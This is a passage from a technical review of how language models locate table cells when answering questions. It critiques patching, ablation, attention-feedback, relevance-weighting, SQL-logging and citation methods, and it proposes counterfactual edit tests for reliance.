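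The researchers also claim that column positions are evenly spaced along a straight line inside the model. This is harder to accept because they multiplied the average difference by 8 before adding it, although on an evenly spaced line adding it once should move the model by one column. They also made a separate vector for each distance. In Qwen3-4B, the effects of shifting one to four columns to the right were 0.20, 0.45, 0.47 and 1.08, while those of shifting to the left were all between 0.30 and 0.37. Only the shift of four columns to the right moved the logits all the way.

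They also argue that the vectors add up, since the vector for one column plus the vector for three works about as well as the vector for four. But average differences tend to add up however the positions are arranged. Suppose four columns had the unevenly spaced positions 1, 4, 9 and 16. The average difference would be 5 between neighbouring columns, 10 between columns two apart and 15 between columns three apart, so the differences would still add up (5 + 10 = 15).

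A related analysis compared queries and keys averaged by column number. In 20 selected heads of Qwen3-4B, queries and keys matched best when their column numbers agreed. The researchers had picked these heads for that pattern, so finding it there proves little. In the Llama models, all the scores were negative, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the heads suppress irrelevant columns. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so negative scores alone don't show suppression.

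### Questions that need several cells

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the same heads handle longer questions by asking for 2 to 11 cells at once, from either one column or one row. When the cells came from one column, removing the same 20 row-alignment heads cut accuracy from 81.8% to 0.4%, which shows that the model needs those heads for this task too.

The researchers also conclude that the model finds all the cells in parallel, in a single pass, but the ablation can't establish that. If each lookup succeeded only 5.2% of the time, as in the single-cell test, two independent lookups would both succeed 0.3% of the time whether the model made them together or one after the other. The model also writes its answers as a list, so it could consult the table again before each item. Patching the states before the first item could show whether those states already determine the later items.

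### Limits of interventions

Every intervention except probing can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. No ordinary prompt makes 20 heads output zero, or hides a table in layers 1–8 and reveals it in layer 9. If the model then fails, the cause may be the disturbance rather than the missing information. Patching disturbs the model less because each copied state comes from a real run, but the combination of states is still artificial.

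Backup pathways cause the opposite error. If two routes carry the 10 to the answer, blocking either one alone may do no harm, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters. The small loss after removing the column-alignment heads could partly reflect such a backup. To check, a researcher can remove those heads and disturb the bar count at the same time. If the combined damage is much greater than the sum of the separate losses, each route was probably compensating for the loss of the other.

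Research on ordinary text gives some reason to expect that models find cells in several ways. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied how models retrieve items that a prompt has linked together. The prevailing account was that a model tracks an item's group by the group's place in the order. The paper adds two other mechanisms, finding the group by the name in the question and following a pointer to the answer itself. In a table, a model might find Japan's row by name and the silver column by position. That would fit the difference between row and column heads in Qwen3-4B, although the paper didn't test tables of this kind.

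Even a successful patch doesn't show where the model learned to do the task. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that a component's state can affect the output even when other components produced that state, and that results depend on the corrupted prompt and output measure. These limits matter more for explaining the model's design than for testing reliance. An answer depends on Japan's 10 if changing the information from that cell changes the answer.

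The largest gap is between these lookups and questions about real tables. Zhang and colleagues used simple headers, random values and questions that repeated the headers exactly. Qwen3-4B scored 90.0% on these questions, while a later version of the same model scored 52.0% on Wang and colleagues' sample of WikiTableQuestions. Many questions in that sample require counting, comparison or arithmetic, which the three-stage account doesn't cover.

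The nearest related studies don't fill this gap. *TinySQL* examines how models write queries, not how they read values from cells. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) applies patching and ablation to a model that predicts missing values in tables, but that model isn't a language model and doesn't answer written questions. On both of the paper's synthetic datasets, removing one head did more damage than removing any other, but the layer where the effect peaked differed between the tasks. If language models behave similarly, the heads that matter for question A may differ from those that matter for question B, "Which nation won the most gold medals?"

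Patching could test question B directly. The clean prompt gives China 13 gold medals and the corrupted prompt gives it 5, so the answer should change from "China" to "Japan". If the model compares the numbers, copying the early-layer state at the 13 from the clean run into the corrupted run should bring "China" back. A model that always names the first nation in the table would answer "China" in both runs, leaving no difference to restore.

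## Systems that score or record the cells they use

Most of the tests so far need extra runs of the model for every question. Some developers have instead built a check into the system that scores or records the cells used for each answer. The check may track the model's attention, the content that reaches the model, or the computation that produces the answer, and each gives different evidence about whether the model relied on those cells.

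### Attention as feedback

After their pilot study of attention, Kwok and colleagues built TABALIGN, a system that scores a model's attention while the model works through a question. It has five stages:

1. A planner, LLaDA-8B, receives the question, the column names and types, and up to 15 sample values. It writes a plan using six operations: filter, sort, aggregate, look up, compare and select. Each step ends with a tag that names a column and sometimes a row.
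2. Software turns each tag into a cell mask, which has a 1 for every cell the step should use and a 0 for every other cell.
3. A second model, Qwen3-VL-8B, reads the current table and the next step of the plan. It calls a tool, such as a filter, which produces a new table.
4. A verifier calculates the overlap score between this model's attention and the mask. It then rescales the score with a two-parameter curve, which the researchers fitted to predict whether a run would end in a correct answer.
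5. The system adds the score and a short rationale to the model's next prompt. The model can take up to six steps. If the score stops improving and the table stops changing, the system returns the answer from the highest-scoring step.

In one example, the question asks for a company's total liabilities and equity "as reported". The model selected rows that gave 60,513, but the answer was 62,740. The step got full marks on a score based on its text, but its overlap score was only 0.068 because the model had attended to the "as adjusted" figures. A second attempt found the right number.

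The verifier can't catch every error of this kind. For question A, "How many silver medals did Japan win?", a tag that names only the silver column marks the 9, the 10 and the 2. With the invented weights used earlier, those cells get 0.18 of the table's 0.40 attention, an overlap of 0.45. The overlap is still 0.45 if every row's weights move up one row, which shifts the attention on Japan to China.

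### What the accuracy figures compare

To test the feedback, Kwok and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B both write and carry out the plans, and changed only the score it received. They used 200 questions from each of six datasets, except in the last two rows of the table.

| Feedback | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| "No reward" | 70.0 |
| Matching numbers | 73.6 |
| Similarity of meaning | 74.2 |
| Word overlap with the question | 77.1 |
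| Attention overlap | 81.9 |
| Attention overlap, human-labelled cells with 20% noise | 86.3 |
| Attention overlap, human-labelled cells | 88.3 |

Attention feedback scored 4.8 points higher than the best text-based feedback, a difference of about three standard errors. Most of the lead came from HiTab (13.0 points) and WikiTableQuestions (9.1 points). On TabFact and TAT-QA, the two scored almost the same.

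The 11.9-point gain over "no reward" is misleading. On the five datasets that can be compared, the "no reward" scores are the same as those of plain Qwen3-VL-8B, which answers directly from a picture of the table. That baseline has no plan and no tools, so the gain includes their effects as well as that of feedback. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 77.0% when it worked in steps without a plan, which leaves 4.9 points for planning and attention feedback together. No published run uses the plan without the feedback.

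Two of the text-based scores, and a combination of them, left the planned system below 77.0%. Poor feedback may therefore make results worse, so attention feedback could beat it without being better than no feedback.

The 88.3% isn't a reliable upper bound either. Human labels exist only for the 1,600 tables used to fit the verifier, and none of these are in the test sets, so the runs with human labels must have used different questions from those in the test sets. There were also only 60 runs per dataset.

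More surprisingly, accuracy fell by just two points when the researchers flipped each cell's label with a probability of 20%, and it stayed above the 81.9% that the system achieved with its own masks. If one cell in eight is relevant, as the agreement figures for these labels suggest, then out of 1,000 cells the noisy mask correctly marks 100 and wrongly marks 175, so only 36% of the marked cells are relevant. The system's own masks may have been even worse, since 83.7% of the steps that Qwen3-VL-8B planned contained a hallucinated column. The questions tested with noisy labels may also have been easier. Or the feedback may help for some reason other than pointing to the right cells, which a run with random masks would test.

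With LLaDA-8B as the planner, the full system averaged 90.6% on a slightly different set of six datasets, compared with 74.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B alone. This average may be unreliable. With 200 questions, every score should be a multiple of 0.5%, but the WikiTableQuestions score is 94.12%, so some questions must be missing. If they were failed runs, the true accuracy is lower. In an appendix comparing the length of runs with the two planners, the full system's accuracy is also only 57.1% on 198 TAT-QA questions and 2.1% on 142 HiTab questions, compared with 91.4% and 82.5% in the main results. A stricter scoring rule or a different set of runs could account for the difference, but the paper doesn't explain it.

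Kwok and colleagues found that in 67% of failed runs, the model gave its final answer at the first step and ignored the plan, which had 5.7 steps on average. They counted 507 failures, but the main results imply only about 170 on the same datasets, so this percentage probably also comes from the lower-scoring runs.

Feedback can't help a run that ends at its first step, because the score appears only in the model's next prompt. Runs averaged 1.63 steps, so at least 37% must have ended at the first step, before any feedback.

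### Why better answers don't show reliance

Even if all the accuracy figures were reliable, they would not show that attention to the planned cells caused the correct answers. A low score prompts the model to try again, and it may succeed on the second attempt whether or not it relies on those cells. To separate the two effects, researchers could give the model a score from an unrelated question. If accuracy rose as much as it does with the real score, the benefit would come from the extra attempt.

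The verifier would also give a high score to a run in which the model attends to Japan's 10 but recalls the answer. The curve in stage 4 can't correct for this, because the researchers fitted it to whether the final answer was right, and a right answer can come from either the table or recall.

Training a model for a high attention score can weaken the score as evidence of which cells the model uses. This risk applies only partly to TABALIGN, which doesn't retrain the answering model but does favour the highest-scoring step when progress stalls, and so selects for attention that happens to match the mask. Anyone who does train on an attention score needs to run an edit test before and after. If the average overlap rose from 0.12 to 0.50 but the model followed 70% of counterfactual edits both times, training would have changed the model's attention but not how often it followed the edits.

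### Weighting the table before the model answers

Another approach changes what the answering model receives. Patnaik, Changwal and colleagues (2024), in *CABINET*, gave every table token a relevance score and used it to shrink the content that seemed irrelevant. If $e_p$ is the vector for token $p$ as it enters the answering model, CABINET replaces it with

$$e'_p=\eta_p\,e_p,\qquad \eta_p=\lambda_1\,\eta^{\text{learned}}_p+\lambda_2\,\eta^{\text{cell}}_p$$

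Here $\eta_p$ is the token's relevance score, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight its two parts. The learned part comes from an encoder that reads the question and table together and gives each token a number between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the encoder together with the answering model, without labels for the relevant cells, so the encoder learned to favour content that led to correct answers.

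The cell part of the score is either 0 or 1. One model, trained on about 300 handwritten examples, writes a sentence describing the rows and columns needed. A second model uses the sentence to list the contents of the matching cells, and every cell whose text appears on the list gets a 1. This can give a 1 to the wrong cell when two cells contain the same text.

Patnaik and colleagues designed CABINET to avoid a weakness of systems that cut the table down first, which is that they can remove cells needed for the answer. In their example, the task is to find the most points an opponent scored in a game that a football team lost. An earlier system, DATER, kept only one week's game and answered 38, but the correct answer, 45, was in the next week's row. CABINET kept every row and answered correctly. At the time, it set new records on three table datasets, including WikiTableQuestions. Its answering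 model was far smaller than current ones, so its importance now is mainly historical.

A relevance score of zero is stronger evidence that the answering model didn't use a token than an attention weight of zero is, because a zero score removes the token's content before the model can copy it anywhere. A high score shows only that the content was available to the model.

The system as a whole can still rely on a cell that the encoder scores 0. For question B, "Which nation won the most gold medals?", the encoder could compare the 13, 7 and 1 itself, then give "China" a score of 1 and everything else a 0. The answering model would receive only "China", but the system's answer would still depend on the gold numbers. An edit test therefore has to change the table before the encoder reads it. If someone changes the 13 to 5 but keeps the old scores, the system will still answer "China" and will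 wrongly appear not to depend on the number.

More recent systems have returned to removing content. In TabTrim, a 2026 system by Kwok and colleagues, a trained model removes irrelevant rows and columns from each intermediate table. The larger version of TabTrim scored 79.4% on WikiTableQuestions and 91.2% on TabFact. As with a relevance score of zero, the answering model can't directly use a removed cell, but the model that decided to remove it may have used it. As in DATER, the answering model can't recover a row that the system removed by mistake.

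### Answering through a log of queries

Executed queries provide a more direct record. Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable LLM-Based Table Question Answering*, introduced Plan-of-SQLs, in which a language model writes the queries and a database program computes the answer. The language model first breaks the question into small steps in ordinary language, then translates each step into an SQL query with at most one condition. The database runs the queries in order, each on the table that the previous one produced. For question A, the steps could be:

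1. Select the rows where Nation is "Japan".
2. Return the value in the Silver column.

The system shows the user every intermediate table and highlights the rows, columns and cells that each step selected. Because the last query produces the answer, the user can run the queries again and get the same result. Nguyen and colleagues therefore call the explanations 100% faithful. But if a query causes an error, the system asks a language model to answer directly. The log should mark these cases, because the queries didn't produce the answer.

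With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, Plan-of-SQLs scored 82.7% on TabFact and 59.3% on WikiTableQuestions. Binder, whose queries can also call a language model, scored 84.6% and 58.9%. Plan-of-SQLs therefore kept a log with little loss of accuracy compared with similar systems of the time. It needed four calls to a language model per question, against 50 for Binder.

To test whether the explanations help people, Nguyen and colleagues asked 32 computer science students to predict each system's answer to TabFact statements from its explanation. They collected about 200 responses for each of four systems. The students were right 93.0% of the time with Plan-of-SQLs and 86.5% with DATER, the next best. The difference is about two standard errors if the responses are treated as independent, but each student gave several, so it is less certain than that. The test also measures how clear the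 explanations are more than whether the system relied on the cells they show. The Plan-of-SQLs explanation shows the table at each stage, so a reader can often work out the answer from the last step.

Three GPT models also acted as judges, and on average they ranked the Plan-of-SQLs explanations highest. In a harder test, the judges saw a system's answer and had to decide whether it was correct. On TabFact, they were right 72% to 77% of the time with Plan-of-SQLs and 50% to 71% with the other systems. But a judge who always replied "correct" would have scored about 83% with Plan-of-SQLs, if that system was right about as often in this test as in the main results. The Plan-of-SQLs explanations were more useful than those of the other systems, but the judges still weren't good at using them to find errors.

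With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, accuracy on TabFact fell from 76.7% to 64.2% when a language model, rather than SQL, transformed the tables. Allowing queries with several conditions made almost no difference (76.65%), so the system's gain came mostly from planning in ordinary language and running the SQL queries.

### Why the query was written

A query log shows which cells the database computed on, but not why the language model wrote that query. In Plan-of-SQLs, the model sees both the table and the question when it makes the plan. For question B, it could write a query that sorts the nations by gold medals. It could also write a query that only selects China's row, either because it compared the numbers itself or because it recalled that China usually wins. The log would be the same for either reason.

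Changing China's 13 to 5 separates all three cases, if the researcher tests the old query and also lets the system write a new one:

| How the system reaches "China" | Old query on the edited table | New run on the edited table |
|---|---|---|
| SQL sorts the nations by gold medals | Japan | Japan |
| The language model compares the numbers, then selects China's row | China | Japan |
| The language model recalls that China wins, then selects China's row | China | China |

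Rerunning the old query shows which cells that query depends on, while rerunning the system from scratch shows which cells the whole system relies on, including those the language model read while planning.

A test also needs to edit the cells used in conditions. For question A, a query could find Japan by its 7 golds instead of its name. This query still returns the correct answer, 14, when the 10 is changed to 14. Changing the 7 to 8 exposes it, because the query then finds no row.

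Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that Plan-of-SQLs isn't completely interpretable, because a language model writes the steps and its internal reasoning remains hidden. They also found that errors often start in the plan, for example when it leaves out a necessary condition. A reader can spot such an omission in the log, but can't tell from it whether the model based a valid query on an answer it had recalled.

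### Asking for the cells behind an answer

Researchers can also ask a model to cite cells directly. In *ViTaB-A*, Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this on 200 HiTab tables with open models from four families. They labelled the rows and columns so that a model could cite a cell as "B3", for example. In one task, the models answered questions; in another, they received the correct answer and had to cite the supporting cells. The table shows averages for models with about 4 billion parameters.

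| Table format | Correct answers (%) | Correct citations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 55.1 | 25.6 |
| JSON | 55.2 | 0.9 |
| Picture | 48.7 | 33.9 |

Alqurnawi and colleagues conclude that answering and citing are separate abilities. The JSON result supports this, since the models answered as well from JSON as from Markdown but cited almost no cells correctly. With JSON, they probably found many of the values but couldn't work out the row numbers. With Markdown, they named the right row 71.6% of the time but the right column only 30.0% of the time. A wrong citation is therefore weak evidence that a model didn't use the right cell.

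Larger systems of prompts do better. *TraceBack* (Anvekar, Park and colleagues, 2026) starts from a question and a finished answer. It uses a series of calls to GPT-4o to select columns, filter rows, split the question into smaller ones and find the cells that answer each. The researchers tested it on about 1,500 examples in which annotators had linked each phrase of the answer to its supporting cells, including cells needed only for intermediate steps. The table shows precision, then recall, in percent.

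| Method | ToTTo | FeTaQA | AIT-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted with examples | 14.5 / 10.1 | 27.4 / 17.8 | 2.2 / 4.3 |
| Gradients and attention in Qwen3-30B-A3B | 42.7 / 53.8 | 56.5 / 44.2 | 19.2 / 97.1 |
| TraceBack | 74.2 / 67.1 | 89.8 / 78.8 | 52.4 / 95.2 |

The method based on gradients and attention found nearly all the relevant cells in AIT-QA, but about four out of five cells it marked were irrelevant. TraceBack was much more precise on all three datasets. But it starts with a finished answer and looks for cells that could support it. If a model answered from memory that Japan won 10 silver medals, TraceBack could cite Japan's silver cell just as easily as if the model had read the cell.

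Anvekar and colleagues also propose FairScore, a way to score citations without human labels. It turns the cited cells and the answer into short factual statements and checks which ones match. This penalizes citations of cells needed only for comparison. For question B, the statement that Japan won 7 gold medals doesn't match the answer "China", so FairScore counts citing the 7 as an error, although the widest labelling rule requires that citation.

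### Editing the cited cell

Both benchmarks score citations against labelled cells, so a correct citation could still be unused. A counterfactual edit can test for this. Suppose a model answers question A with 10 and cites Japan's silver cell. The researcher changes that cell to 14 and asks for the answer and citation again:

| New answer | New citation | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Japan's silver | The model relied on the cell and cited it |
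| 10 | Japan's silver | The citation is correct, but the model didn't rely on the cell |
| 14 | China's silver | The model relied on Japan's cell but cited the wrong one |

If a separate system such as TraceBack supplies the citations, the researcher has to give the edited table to the model that answered the question. Rerunning only the citation system would test how it selects cells, not which cells the answering model relied on.

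Edits to uncited cells show whether a citation is complete. A model that answers question B and cites only "China" may have compared all three gold numbers. If changing the 13 to 5 makes it answer "Japan", it relied on a number it didn't cite.
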